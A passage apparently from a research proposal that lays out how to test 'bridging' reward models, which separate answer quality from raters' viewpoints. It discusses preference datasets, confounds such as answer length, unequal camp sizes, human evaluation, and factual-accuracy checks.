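Here q is an answer's quality score, v is its position on the axis, and f_u is the rater's position. The developer would use only q to train the chat model. Suppose 90% of one camp (f = +1) prefers the refusal on the pet question and 90% of the other (f = −1) prefers the list of methods. The two answers then differ by 2.2 in v but have the same q, whether the camps are equal in size or split 80/20. Training on q would not favor either answer, so raters should also see a third, such as one that advises against hitting and explains how to hold a dog back safely.

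The trial also needs data in which raters' positions can be detected. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divided raters' preferences into a shared part and a personal part. They applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. In both datasets, including the personal part did not make predictions on new comparisons more accurate. The method did detect strong differences in simulations. When simulated raters had opposing tastes, a rater's own estimated preferences predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another rater's did.

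Despite the null result, real raters may have stable differences that are too weak for the method to detect or of a kind it misses. But if a bridging model can't find any camps in a dataset, it will learn roughly the same scores as ordinary training. Stray and colleagues point out further gaps in the same two datasets. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same answers, and Community Alignment contains no political prompts.

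Giving all raters a common set of contested comparisons, with a few repeats, would avoid this problem. The number of axes would need testing on held-out ratings, as Andreou and Sirivianos did. In preference data the main axis may well be length or format, since those cause so much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A one-axis model would then favor answers of a length that suits everyone, and do little for people in a political or religious minority.

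The camps should be unequal in size, because if they are equal, the average of their approval rates is the same as the overall approval rate. The researchers could then train three reward models on the same ratings, one using majority labels, one using averages and one using bridging, and use each to train a copy of the same chat model. New raters from every camp would judge the answers, because an AI judge can't replace them.

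Finally, the test should include factual questions that one camp tends to get wrong. Without them, a trial could show higher approval in every camp without revealing that bridging had lowered the scores of correct answers.
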